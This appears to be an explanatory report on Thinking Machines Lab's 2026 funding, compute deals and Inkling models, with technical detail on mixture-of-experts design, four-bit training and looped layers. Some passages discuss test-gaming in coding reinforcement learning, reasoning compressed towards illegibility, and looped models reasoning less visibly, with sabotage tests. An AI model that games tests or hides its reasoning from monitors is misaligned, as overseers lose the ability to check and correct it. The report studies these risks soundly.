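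At OpenAI, she was to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Her explanation for leaving is plausible, and no published evidence contradicts it. Some readers may doubt it because she returned to work quickly, and to a job that sounds demanding, but Ramesh suggests that a specialised research post would have clearer limits than a founder's job, where the demands never really stop.

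The seven months she described began around the turn of the year, so they cover the January departures and almost all of Chintala's time as CTO up to that point. Her description suggests that the company was working extremely hard to release Inkling, but doesn't show whether Murati, Chintala or the founders together set the pace.

Weng's departure left Murati and Schulman as the only two of the company's six founders still there. Chintala had been at the company for about eight months by then.

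### A gigawatt of Nvidia chips

On 10 March 2026, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab announced a multi-year agreement for the lab to use at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, to train its models and run its products. Nvidia gave early 2027 as the target for deployment, so none of the models the company released in 2026 could have depended on them.

A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power. AI companies often describe large clusters by their power use because electricity can be harder to obtain than chips, and because a new chip may do several times as much work as one from the previous generation. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compared one gigawatt to the needs of roughly 750,000 homes, or about 1.3 kilowatts each.

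Engineers install the chips in racks, which are tall cabinets of connected machines. Suppose, as a round number for illustration, that one rack and its cooling used 200 kilowatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it would run:

1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 racks

If each rack holds 72 graphics chips, as Nvidia's earlier GB300 racks do, the total would be 360,000 chips. The actual number will depend on how much power a Vera Rubin rack draws and how much of the gigawatt goes to cooling and other equipment.

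Axios wrote that only the largest AI labs had approached this scale, and took the agreement as a sign that Murati intended to compete with them rather than just build tools for other developers' models. Axios seems right about her intention, but it is unclear whether the company can pay for the chips. The commitment runs to tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes 'significant investment' in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Nvidia also bought a further stake in the company, but neither side disclosed its size.

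The two companies also agreed to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips, and to widen access to open models. The systems work is the part of the agreement closest to Chintala's experience, since Nvidia's engineers had worked on PyTorch for years.

No report has linked Chintala to the deal, however. The announcement quotes Murati and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and does not mention him. Nvidia had been a shareholder since the seed round in 2025, so Murati did not need her new CTO to introduce her. He may have helped convince Nvidia that her company could make good use of so many chips, but that is a guess based on his job and history.

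### Renting from Google

Until the Vera Rubin systems arrive, the company has to use other hardware. It had rented some from Google since 2025, and on 22 April Google Cloud (2026) announced an expanded agreement that gave it access to Nvidia's GB300 racks. TechCrunch described the agreement as a multibillion-dollar deal. Nvidia said the lab was using the racks to expand Tinker.

Google said training and serving in early tests ran twice as fast as on the previous generation of chips. It did not describe the tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from Nvidia's newer chips and how much from Google's network and software.

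The network is especially important for reinforcement learning, because the chips that train the model have to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate its attempts. For a model with 200 billion weights, this means moving 400 gigabytes, possibly many times an hour, and a slow connection would leave expensive chips idle.

Thinking Machines Lab also rented much of the software that manages its machines. Google's tools stored its data, distributed work across the cluster and repaired some faults automatically. Myle Ott, a founding researcher at the company, said in Google's announcement that this let the team focus on what was unique to it, such as Tinker and reinforcement learning.

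Under Chintala, the company bought much of its infrastructure from Google and had its own engineers work on the layers above. That was a sensible choice for a company of 140 people, but it shows that appointing an infrastructure specialist did not mean building everything in-house.

### "Little to show"

On 21 May, Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026) reported that, after 15 months, the company had "little to show for all that promise and capital". One source close to the company called Tinker a "me too" product that seemed designed to remind people the company still existed. Another person familiar with the company said many people were unsure whether it had a plan.

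Ten days earlier, the company had previewed its interaction models, which it built to let people interrupt and speak naturally. Several of Puck's sources found the preview useful but disappointing for a company with so much money. Manos Koukoumidis, founder of the AI start-up Oumi, thought the research worth exploring but did not understand why this company in particular had chosen to do it. He wondered whether it had a strategy that outsiders could not see, was struggling to find one, or had too many researchers with different goals.

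Most of these critics were anonymous, and Puck exaggerated when it wrote that the company had "fully dropped off the radar" after launching Tinker. The company had since opened Tinker to everyone and signed the agreements with Nvidia and Google. But the critics' main complaint was fair in May, because the company had raised about $2 billion without releasing a model of its own for general use or giving investors much idea of how it would earn that money back.

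Less than eight weeks later, on 15 July, the company released Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes it as a model trained from scratch, with its full weights available. A model of that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have been well under way while Puck's sources were wondering what the company was doing. The company could no longer be criticised for having no model, and it went on to release others in the same family, but the question about revenue remained open after Inkling's release.

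### The $40 billion round

On 3 September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. Accel, which had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead the new round.

The Information soon raised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, and added that Nvidia would supply about half. Many other outlets had already published the first figure, as Dina (2026) explained in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The two sums therefore come from successive versions of the same story. The difference matters a great deal to existing shareholders, who would give up a much larger part of the company in the bigger round:

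| New investment | Valuation afterwards | New investment as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $41 billion | 2.4% |
| $5 billion | $45 billion | 11.1% |
| $6 billion | $46 billion | 13.0% |

Dina cited a post by the reporter Amir Efrati saying that the later details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its investors. The firm had led the seed round, so it was in a good position to know the terms. A high valuation would also increase the value of its stake on paper.

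A $40 billion valuation would be more than three times that of July 2025, but less than the $50 billion Murati had been seeking before the January departures. Nvidia's willingness to invest at that price is weaker evidence of the company's value than the same offer from an investor with nothing to sell to it, because some of Nvidia's money would presumably return as payment for chips, either directly or through a company that rents them out.

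The round was still unfinished in November. On the 6th, Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* gave the same figures and said that the company had announced the start of the round the day before and that the earlier talks at $50 billion had broken down. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so its account of an official announcement is doubtful.

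As of 5 December 2026, no one had reported that the round had closed. The first Vera Rubin systems are due within months, and even $6 billion would cover only a fraction of a commitment worth tens of billions. The company will probably have to spread the cost over several years and pay for much of it from revenue or further fundraising.

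## What models has the company released since, and how were they built?

Thinking Machines Lab previewed its first model, for live voice and video conversation, in May 2026, and has since released four models in the Inkling family. None has been the strongest open-weight model overall, but the second generation, which came out in November, is far more capable than the first. Infrastructure work made the models faster and cheaper to train and run, but their new skills seem to come more from training data and reinforcement learning.

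### A voice model without turns

Most voice assistants take turns with the user. A small program called a voice-activity detector waits for a pause, treats it as the end of the user's turn, and passes the recording to the model. The model takes in nothing new while it replies. If a customer reporting a burst pipe stops to look for a policy number, the detector may pass on half a sentence, and the assistant will answer it.

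Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published on 11 May, describes an alternative that works in steps of 200 milliseconds. In each step, the model takes in the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. There are no fixed turns, so the model learns when to speak as part of its ordinary training. It can stay silent while the customer looks for the policy number, or interrupt if the customer points the camera at the wrong pipe. It can also speak while it listens, which live translation requires.

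The interaction model has to produce output five times a second, so it cannot stop to reason for half a minute. For harder tasks, it sends the whole conversation to a slower model that reasons, searches the web and uses other software in the background. The interaction model keeps talking in the meantime and brings in the results when they fit the conversation.

The company used only light processing to prepare sound and images for the main model, whereas many multimodal systems use large, separate networks. Its software cuts each image into patches of 40 by 40 pixels and converts sound into a chart of how strong each pitch is. A few small layers turn these into the same kind of data as text, and the company trained all the parts together from scratch. The previewed model had 276 billion weights, with 12 billion active at a time. The company's larger models were too slow for live conversation.

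Software for running language models is usually built for a long prompt followed by a long answer, but a live conversation sends it five tiny requests a second, each with its own overhead. To run live conversations quickly, the engineers kept each one open in the chip's memory and added every new fifth of a second to it. They contributed a version of this feature to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. They also wrote kernels for very small calculations, using an approach that PyTorch and the coding company Cursor had developed.

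They also greatly reduced the slowdown from Horace He's batch-invariant kernels, which keep a model's results the same however many people are using it. In 2025, his improved version still slowed a test by about 60%. The new kernels slowed the whole system by less than 5%. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the slowdown was now small enough for everyday use.

The company compared the model with voice systems from OpenAI and Google, among others:

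| Test | Interaction model | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2, maximum reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions in a spoken conversation | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| Answering questions about video | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% |

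The model replied faster and handled interruptions much better than any rival, but it was not the most intelligent. Adding the background model raised its score on a test of spoken reasoning problems from 75.7% to 96.5%, almost matching the best rival's 96.6%.

The company also wrote or adapted several tests. One required the model to count a person's exercise repetitions aloud from video. Another required it to speak at set times, for example to pace someone's breathing every four seconds. The company said no existing model could meaningfully do the video tasks, and that rival models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. These results are good evidence that the model can do something new, but not that it is better in general, because the other systems respond only when somebody speaks to them.

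The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote in *Thinking Machines and interaction models* that some of the work was old, some was slightly questionable benchmark gaming, and some was a real technical advance. That seems about right. The Decoder pointed out that earlier models such as Moshi and Nemotron VoiceChat also listened and spoke at the same time, though they were smaller and their developers had focused on speed. Thinking Machines combined continuous conversation with a fairly capable model. OpenAI's later GPT-Live also pairs a model that listens continuously with another that reasons.

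The preview still had difficulty with very long conversations, because sound and video quickly reach the limit of what the model can handle. It also worked much worse over a poor internet connection. The company planned to open it to a small group first and release it more widely later in 2026.

### How Inkling uses 4% of its weights at a time

The company released Inkling, its first model for general use, on 15 July. It has 975 billion weights, accepts text, images and sound, and can take in up to a million tokens at once, about as much text as several long novels. The company intended it, among other uses, to be the background model for live conversation.

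Inkling is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 41 billion of its weights for any one token. In each of its layers, as in other language models, attention relates a token to earlier ones, and then a large block of weights processes each token separately. An ordinary model uses the whole block for every token, while a mixture of experts divides it into many smaller blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them.

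Suppose the insurer gives Inkling a claim containing the word "hail". In most of the layers, the following happens to that token:

1. A small set of weights called the router gives each of 256 experts a score between 0 and 1.
2. The software selects the six experts with the highest scores. It also uses two shared experts, which process every token.
3. These eight experts each carry out their own calculation on the token.
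4. The layer adds up the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

As a smaller example of the last step, suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and selects the top two. It also has one shared expert with a score of 0.5. The three scores in use, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 2.0, so the experts contribute 45%, 30% and 25% of the result.

The router and the experts are trained together. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as insurance or physics, so the name "expert" is misleading. The division of work that emerges is often hard to describe and can become lopsided. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while the others sit idle. Inkling's training software therefore adjusts a separate correction for each expert, which makes overused experts less likely to be chosen.

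According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Inkling uses about 4.2% of its weights for each token, or 41 billion out of 975 billion. This is higher than the 3.1% of experts it uses (8 out of 258) because attention and the first two of the model's 66 layers, which have no separate experts, run for every token. Inkling's share is ordinary for this common design, since by the same measure Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 uses about 3.2% of its weights and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, uses about 5.4%.

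The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all 975 billion weights have to be in memory. At two bytes each, they take up about 2 terabytes, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). The full version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of the older H200. Our insurer could download Inkling, but would probably pay somebody else to run it.

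If every layer compared each token with all earlier ones, the last token of a million-token document would require a million comparisons per layer. To reduce this work, Inkling compares each token with only a fixed number of recent ones in five out of every six layers. At that ratio, 55 of its 66 layers have this limit, and the other 11 compare each token with all earlier ones.

The company also changed how the model tracks word order. Most current models rotate each token's data by an angle that depends on its position. Inkling instead learns how much the distance between two tokens should matter. The company found that this worked better, especially on long texts. Another small component mixes each token's data with that of its immediate neighbours, so the model doesn't have to use attention for nearby words.

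### Pretraining

The company pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic this took:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The factor of six covers the three multiplications per weight that full training needs for each token, as in the comparison with LoRA, plus one addition for each multiplication. Only the active weights count. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens and all of the reinforcement learning, so the real total was probably higher.

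The company trained Inkling on Nvidia's GB300 systems. Each GB300 chip can in theory carry out 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming, for illustration, that the company used 2,000 chips and they sustained 40% of that speed, training would have taken about 64 days. Reliable infrastructure helps prevent faults, and one that stopped such a cluster for a day would waste 2,000 chip-days.

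The company used two optimisers in training, Muon for the large matrices and Adam for everything else. Adam scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts a matrix as a whole. Bernstein's work on modular manifolds, which predates Chintala's arrival, helped the company plan how the training settings would change over the run. It also linked the learning rate to the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. This link kept the weights' overall size stable however long training lasted.

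The training data is much harder to assess. Willison noted that the model card, the developer's description of the model, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The separate documentation on training data contained almost nothing of interest.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, the company fine-tuned Inkling briefly on example answers and then spent most of its post-training computing power on reinforcement learning. The model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, over five times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thinking Machines Lab reported that the model's score on a set of reasoning tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each doubling of training added about the same number of points.

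The training was asynchronous, meaning that some chips kept generating attempts at tasks while others used finished attempts to adjust the model's weights. One attempt at a coding task may take a hundred times as long as another, so if every chip waited for the slowest attempt before each adjustment, most would sit idle. The drawback of asynchronous training is that some attempts come from a slightly out-of-date model, which can make training unstable. The company said training stayed stable over two long runs.

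To reward good answers to open-ended questions, the company used an automated grader with a checklist of what an answer should contain. A checklist alone would encourage the model to list every plausible fact, because some might match. A second grader therefore searched the web to check each factual claim and deducted points for those that failed the check. The company also trained the model to answer some short questions only if it was likely to be right, and otherwise to say that it did not know.

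The company also trained Inkling to forecast real events, with rewards that were highest on average when the model's stated probabilities matched its actual estimates. One such rule penalises the square of the error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 100% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. One who answers 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible.

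It seems to have worked. On ForecastBench, a test of such predictions, a slightly different version of Inkling scored 61.1 without web search, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 61.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 59.1. This was one of the few areas in which Inkling matched leading closed models.

### Adjustable effort and missing grammar

Users can set how much Inkling reasons before it answers. The company trained this ability by specifying an effort level in the model's instructions and penalizing each token the model wrote by an amount matched to that level.

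Suppose a correct answer earns one point. The model can reason briefly, using 2,000 tokens and being right 60% of the time, or at length, using 20,000 tokens and being right 90% of the time. The size of the penalty determines which is better:

| Penalty per million tokens | Average reward, brief reasoning | Average reward, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.60 − 0.002 = 0.598 | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 |
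| 30 points | 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

The model learns to reason at length when the penalty is small and to be brief when it is large. Each penalty comes with different instructions, so one model can learn to do both.

Hugging Face informally tried the effort settings on a few questions. On one about drug interactions, Inkling used 1,893 tokens at medium effort and 3,688 at maximum, and was right both times. On another, about an infographic, it was wrong at medium effort and right at high effort, but at maximum effort it ran past the 6,000 tokens allowed. The results suggest that the highest setting is not always the best.

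During reinforcement learning, Inkling began to omit words from its reasoning that were needed only for grammar. To give an invented example, "the policy began on Monday and the pipe burst on Tuesday, so the damage is covered" might become "policy Mon, burst Tue, covered". The company had not rewarded bad grammar, and attributed the change to pressure for efficiency. It said that the reasoning remained comprehensible and that the final answers were unaffected.

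The habit is harmless as long as people can still follow the reasoning, which developers read to find out why a model did something and sometimes to catch misbehaviour. The same pressure, applied for longer, could produce reasoning that only the model can use.

### What "trained from scratch" means

The company said it had trained Inkling from scratch. This is true of the weights, which came from its own pretraining and not from another developer's model, but it does not mean that the company worked without help.

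Inkling's expert layers largely follow the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model. Copying a published design is normal in the field and transfers none of the original model's knowledge. Inkling's attention layers differ from DeepSeek-V3's. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer who had tried Inkling, said, "It's not the same model as every other model" (IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*).

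Kimi K2.5 is a more significant influence, because a trained model's output carries some of its knowledge and habits. Before reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned Inkling on examples generated by Kimi and other open-weight models. This trained Inkling to attempt tasks well enough to earn some reward, which it needed to improve. The company said this stage took a small fraction of the computing power. That is probably true, but computing power is a poor measure of influence, since a fairly small set of examples can determine how a model lays out its reasoning and uses tools.

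Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, cited this borrowing as one big reason for the company's speed. That is plausible, since a lab of about 150 people that had never released a model didn't have to invent an expert design or pay people to write every early example. But the borrowing would not have spared it the pretraining, which was the most expensive part to get wrong.

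### How good Inkling was

Thinking Machines Lab said on the day of release that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It presented the model as a good starting point for customers who wanted to fine-tune their own. The company's results support both statements:

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Kimi K2.5 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
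|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Working in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 56.4% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 32.4% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
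| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | 81.4% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

Inkling beat Nemotron, the obvious American open-weight rival, on most tests. It also scored higher than Kimi K2.5, which had helped to train it, though sometimes only slightly. GLM 5.2 was well ahead of Inkling at coding and reasoning but did worse on facts and following instructions. The best closed models were much stronger than Inkling at nearly everything except following precise instructions.

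The coding scores are only roughly comparable, because the company tested Inkling with its own software and often used other developers' reported scores for their models. It ran Inkling at almost maximum effort. At lower settings, Inkling matched Nemotron's command-line score with a third as many tokens.

Inkling could also help customise itself. The company asked it to produce a version of itself that never used the letter "e". In about 27 minutes, the model wrote a scoring rule and a fine-tuning program for Tinker, ran the program and tested the result. The task is easy to check and has little practical use, but an insurer without machine-learning staff might well value a model that can set up its own training.

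Inkling was also strong in audio. It scored 56.6% on a test of spoken conversation, while the best open-weight rival tested scored 24.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.8%.

### Inkling-Small

Inkling-Small came out on 30 July, after a preview alongside the larger Inkling. It has 276 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) put its performance close to Inkling's at roughly a quarter of the size. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, gave Inkling-Small 40 points and Inkling 41 on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. No open-weight model of Inkling-Small's size or smaller scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

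It nearly matched a much larger model because the company had improved its training data and methods between the two. Both models had the same post-training, so the gain came mostly from better pretraining, and running the chips faster contributed little.

The smaller model fell furthest behind Inkling on factual knowledge. In the preview it answered 20.9% of short factual questions correctly, compared with Inkling's 43.9%, though the two were level on hard academic questions. A model with fewer weights has less room for facts. Schulman's LoRA study had used an estimate that a network stores about two bits per weight. Good training can improve a small model's reasoning, but it cannot fully make up for this limited capacity. An insurer could supply the missing facts by giving the model its policies to read.

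Inkling-Small is exactly the same size as the interaction model previewed in May and processes sound and images the same way, so the company may have developed both from one design.

### Inkling 2 Small

The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small. It has 594 billion weights, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and 17 billion of them are active. The company made the model available through Tinker before publishing the weights.

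Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Inkling-Small had scored 40 in July, so Artificial Analysis had evidently switched to a much harder version of its index, and scores from the two months are not comparable. On the new version, Inkling 2 Small scored the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and was due to become the highest-scoring open-weight model developed outside China once its weights were public.

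The largest gains were in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Its score on automating office work rose from 5% to 46%, and on a difficult coding test from 5% to 25%. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of them, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. A model rewarded only for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them and does little else, and grading the approach makes this harder. The company also tested early versions with users of the coding tool OpenCode, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

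Inkling 2 Small also invented fewer facts than Inkling-Small, mainly because it answered fewer questions. Out of every 100 factual questions, Inkling-Small attempted 77 and got 32 right, while Inkling 2 Small attempted 53 and got 34 right. Answers that were not right fell from 45 to 19, but correct answers barely increased. This is still an improvement for an insurer, because staff can look up a missing answer more easily than they can spot a false one.

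Inkling 2 Small improved on Inkling-Small but used about 150,000 tokens per task in the index, four times as many, and cost $1.18 per task instead of $0.20. Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score as Inkling 2 Small but cost $7.77 per task.

It did not lead the Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 32.6 on the same index, against 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small before rounding, according to PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum. DeepSeek's model also did better on several of the coding tests that Thinking Machines Lab published:

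| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 14.2% | 17.3% | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 63.4% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 30.8% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 1.9% |

According to the forum post, 17 results appear in the longer model card but not in the launch announcement. They include results from two coding tests on which the model did worse than both DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Developers often put their better results in the announcement, so the table above is probably a favourable selection.

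One of the company's tests was close to Chintala's own field. It gave models ten hours to speed up 69 kernels, the kind of specialised code that model training depends on. Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model, solved an average of 54.25 over four attempts, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The company also reversed part of its earlier design. Inkling 2 Small does not accept sound, and it processes images with a separate network of 292 million weights, a kind of component that the company had left out of its first models. PyTorchKR noted that the company gave no reason. The change makes the model less suited to live conversation, although a background model could still work from a transcript.

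### Training with four-bit numbers

The most substantial infrastructure work behind Inkling 2 Small was on how the computer stored numbers. Jack Cook and colleagues explained it on 13 November in Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*.

Engineers usually train models with 16 bits per number. Fewer bits mean less data to move and faster arithmetic, but also more rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's four-bit format partly compensates by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared eight-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number. On a GB300 chip, arithmetic in this format can run six times as fast as with 16 bits and three times as fast as with eight.

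Rounding affects the forward and backward passes differently. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, errors need to be small. In the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, small random errors matter less because they largely cancel out over many tokens, but errors that all go in one direction don't. If the software always rounded 3.2 down to 3, every such gradient would be too small, and the error would build up over thousands of steps.

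The team used four bits for the forward pass in the expert layers, which hold most of the weights, and eight bits for the backward pass. They also used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. It rounds 3.2 down to 3 in 80% of cases and up to 4 in 20%, so the average is still 3.2. Each result is still wrong, but the errors no longer push the weights in one direction.

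Once the arithmetic was faster, the chips spent more of their time waiting for data from each other, so the team compressed some of that data too.

Pretraining ran 8% faster than it would have with eight-bit numbers throughout, and reinforcement learning ran 20% faster. The format that replaced eight-bit numbers in the forward pass is three times as fast, but the forward pass involves only about a third of the arithmetic in pretraining, so even tripling the speed of all of it would cut the total time by at most 22%. Reinforcement learning gains more because the model spends so much of it generating text, which uses only the forward pass.

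The company used the same number formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, and said it knew of no larger model trained this way. Consistent formats also help avoid the mismatch between generation and training that had made scores collapse in Horace He's 2025 experiment. These methods let the company train more with the chips it had, but did not directly make the model more intelligent.

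### Inkling 2 Mini and its looped layers

Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November. It has 26.4 billion weights and takes up about 20 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop. During a flight, the company's researchers used it to build a simple flight simulator on a MacBook without an internet connection.

Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which means that each token passes through some layers more than once. It passes once through the first layers, three times through the middle 12 and once through the last ones. The model has 24 layers, but each token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer steps, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). As *Primers • Looped Transformers* explains, looping gives a model more depth without adding weights.

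A method for finding square roots shows how repeating one rule can improve an answer. To find the square root of 2, the method divides 2 by a guess, then averages the guess and the result to get the next guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Each step uses the same rule, so only one rule has to be stored. The looped layers can refine the model's internal data in a similar way, though their calculations are far more complicated.

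The extra passes still take time and energy. The model has 3.4 billion active weights, but it uses some of them three times, so it does as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with about 5.4 billion.

To find out what looping improved, the company trained a research version that could run with different numbers of passes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that more passes helped with long documents and reasoning but not with factual knowledge. This fits the result for Inkling-Small, since repeating a layer doesn't add capacity to store facts.

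Looping also raises a safety question, because a model that reasons more inside its layers may write down less of its reasoning for people to check. The company measured how hard a task the research version could complete without writing out any reasoning, judging difficulty by how long a task takes a person. The limit rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.

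Its written reasoning became shorter with more passes but stayed legible, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage tasks in tests. These results are reassuring for now, because a person can easily check most 37-second tasks, but they are weak evidence of how a much larger looped model would behave.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gave the Mini 20 points, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about five times as many active weights:

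| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | 20 |
| Active weights, counting repeated passes | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Tokens written per task | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |

Thinking Machines Lab said looping let the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. That may be true compared with the same model without loops, but the Mini generated 38% more tokens than Qwen. It was still cheaper and faster because each token took much less arithmetic. The overall saving in computation depends on what one counts. Artificial Analysis put it at about 2.8 times, while multiplying the active weights by the tokens in the table gives about 3.6 times.

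The results come from looping, a change to the model's design, as much as from efficient software. Infrastructure work kept the file small. The company trained most of the Mini's weights in the four-bit format it had used for Inkling 2 Small, so users did not have to compress the model afterwards and lose accuracy.

### Where the models stood in early December

The Inkling models were competitive for their size, but larger Chinese models outperformed them. On 4 December, the Chinese developer MiniMax said in *Forge V2.0* (2026) that its recently released M4 had set a new record for open-weight models in coding, long tasks and reasoning with images. It also described reinforcement learning on a model of three trillion weights with a cluster of 10,000 chips. Thinking Machines Lab had not released a model close to that size.

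Closed models were also putting pressure on the company at the cheap end of the market. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.15 per task, was more capable and cheaper than Inkling 2 Mini. The Mini's advantage was that people could run it on their own machines and retrain it.

Doubleword, which hosts models for customers, retired the original Inkling on 30 October, three and a half months after its release, and recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement (Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4*). Inkling had beaten Nemotron on most of the tests at its launch. One provider's decision is weak evidence of demand elsewhere, and Inkling-Small had already made the larger model hard to justify for many uses.

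## How open are the company's models, and who decides what is released?

Anyone can download an Inkling model, change it and sell the result. Thinking Machines Lab keeps the training data and the software that produced the weights, and it alone decides when a model becomes public. All four Inkling models appear to have been public by 28 November 2026.

### What outsiders get

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). An insurer, for example, could fine-tune Inkling on its claims, build a product around it and sell it to other insurers, without paying anyone or publishing its changes. It would have to keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it had changed. The licence does not give it the right to trade under the Inkling name. Meta's licence for Llama was stricter because it required companies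 with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

The code for running Inkling is also open, but people outside the company wrote most of it. Users can run the model with programs such as SGLang, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. For fine-tuning, the company offers the Tinker Cookbook, which works with its own paid service. The model card does not list pretraining code among the released materials, although the company has published some of its software, including Horace He's kernels.

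The company discloses very little about its training data. The model card lists public sources, third parties and synthetic generation as the origins of the data but names no dataset, and the separate documentation that Willison criticised adds almost nothing. The company's page for the Inkling family invites rightsholders to get in touch, but the company provides no list that authors could check for their books.

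PyTorch is open in a much fuller sense:

| | Inkling | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| What people download | Trained weights | Source code and ready-to-run software |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | A similarly permissive BSD-style licence |
| Code that produced it | Mostly private | Public |
| Training data | Private, described in general terms | None needed |
| Record of how it was made | Model cards and research posts | Public history of code changes and discussion |
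| Outsiders' improvements | Go into their own copies | Can go into the official version |

The last row shows the most important difference. An Intel engineer who finds a fault in PyTorch can submit a fix, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone gets it in the next version. If the insurer finds errors in Inkling's assessments of hail damage, it can retrain its own copy, but it has no established way to get that improvement into the next Inkling.

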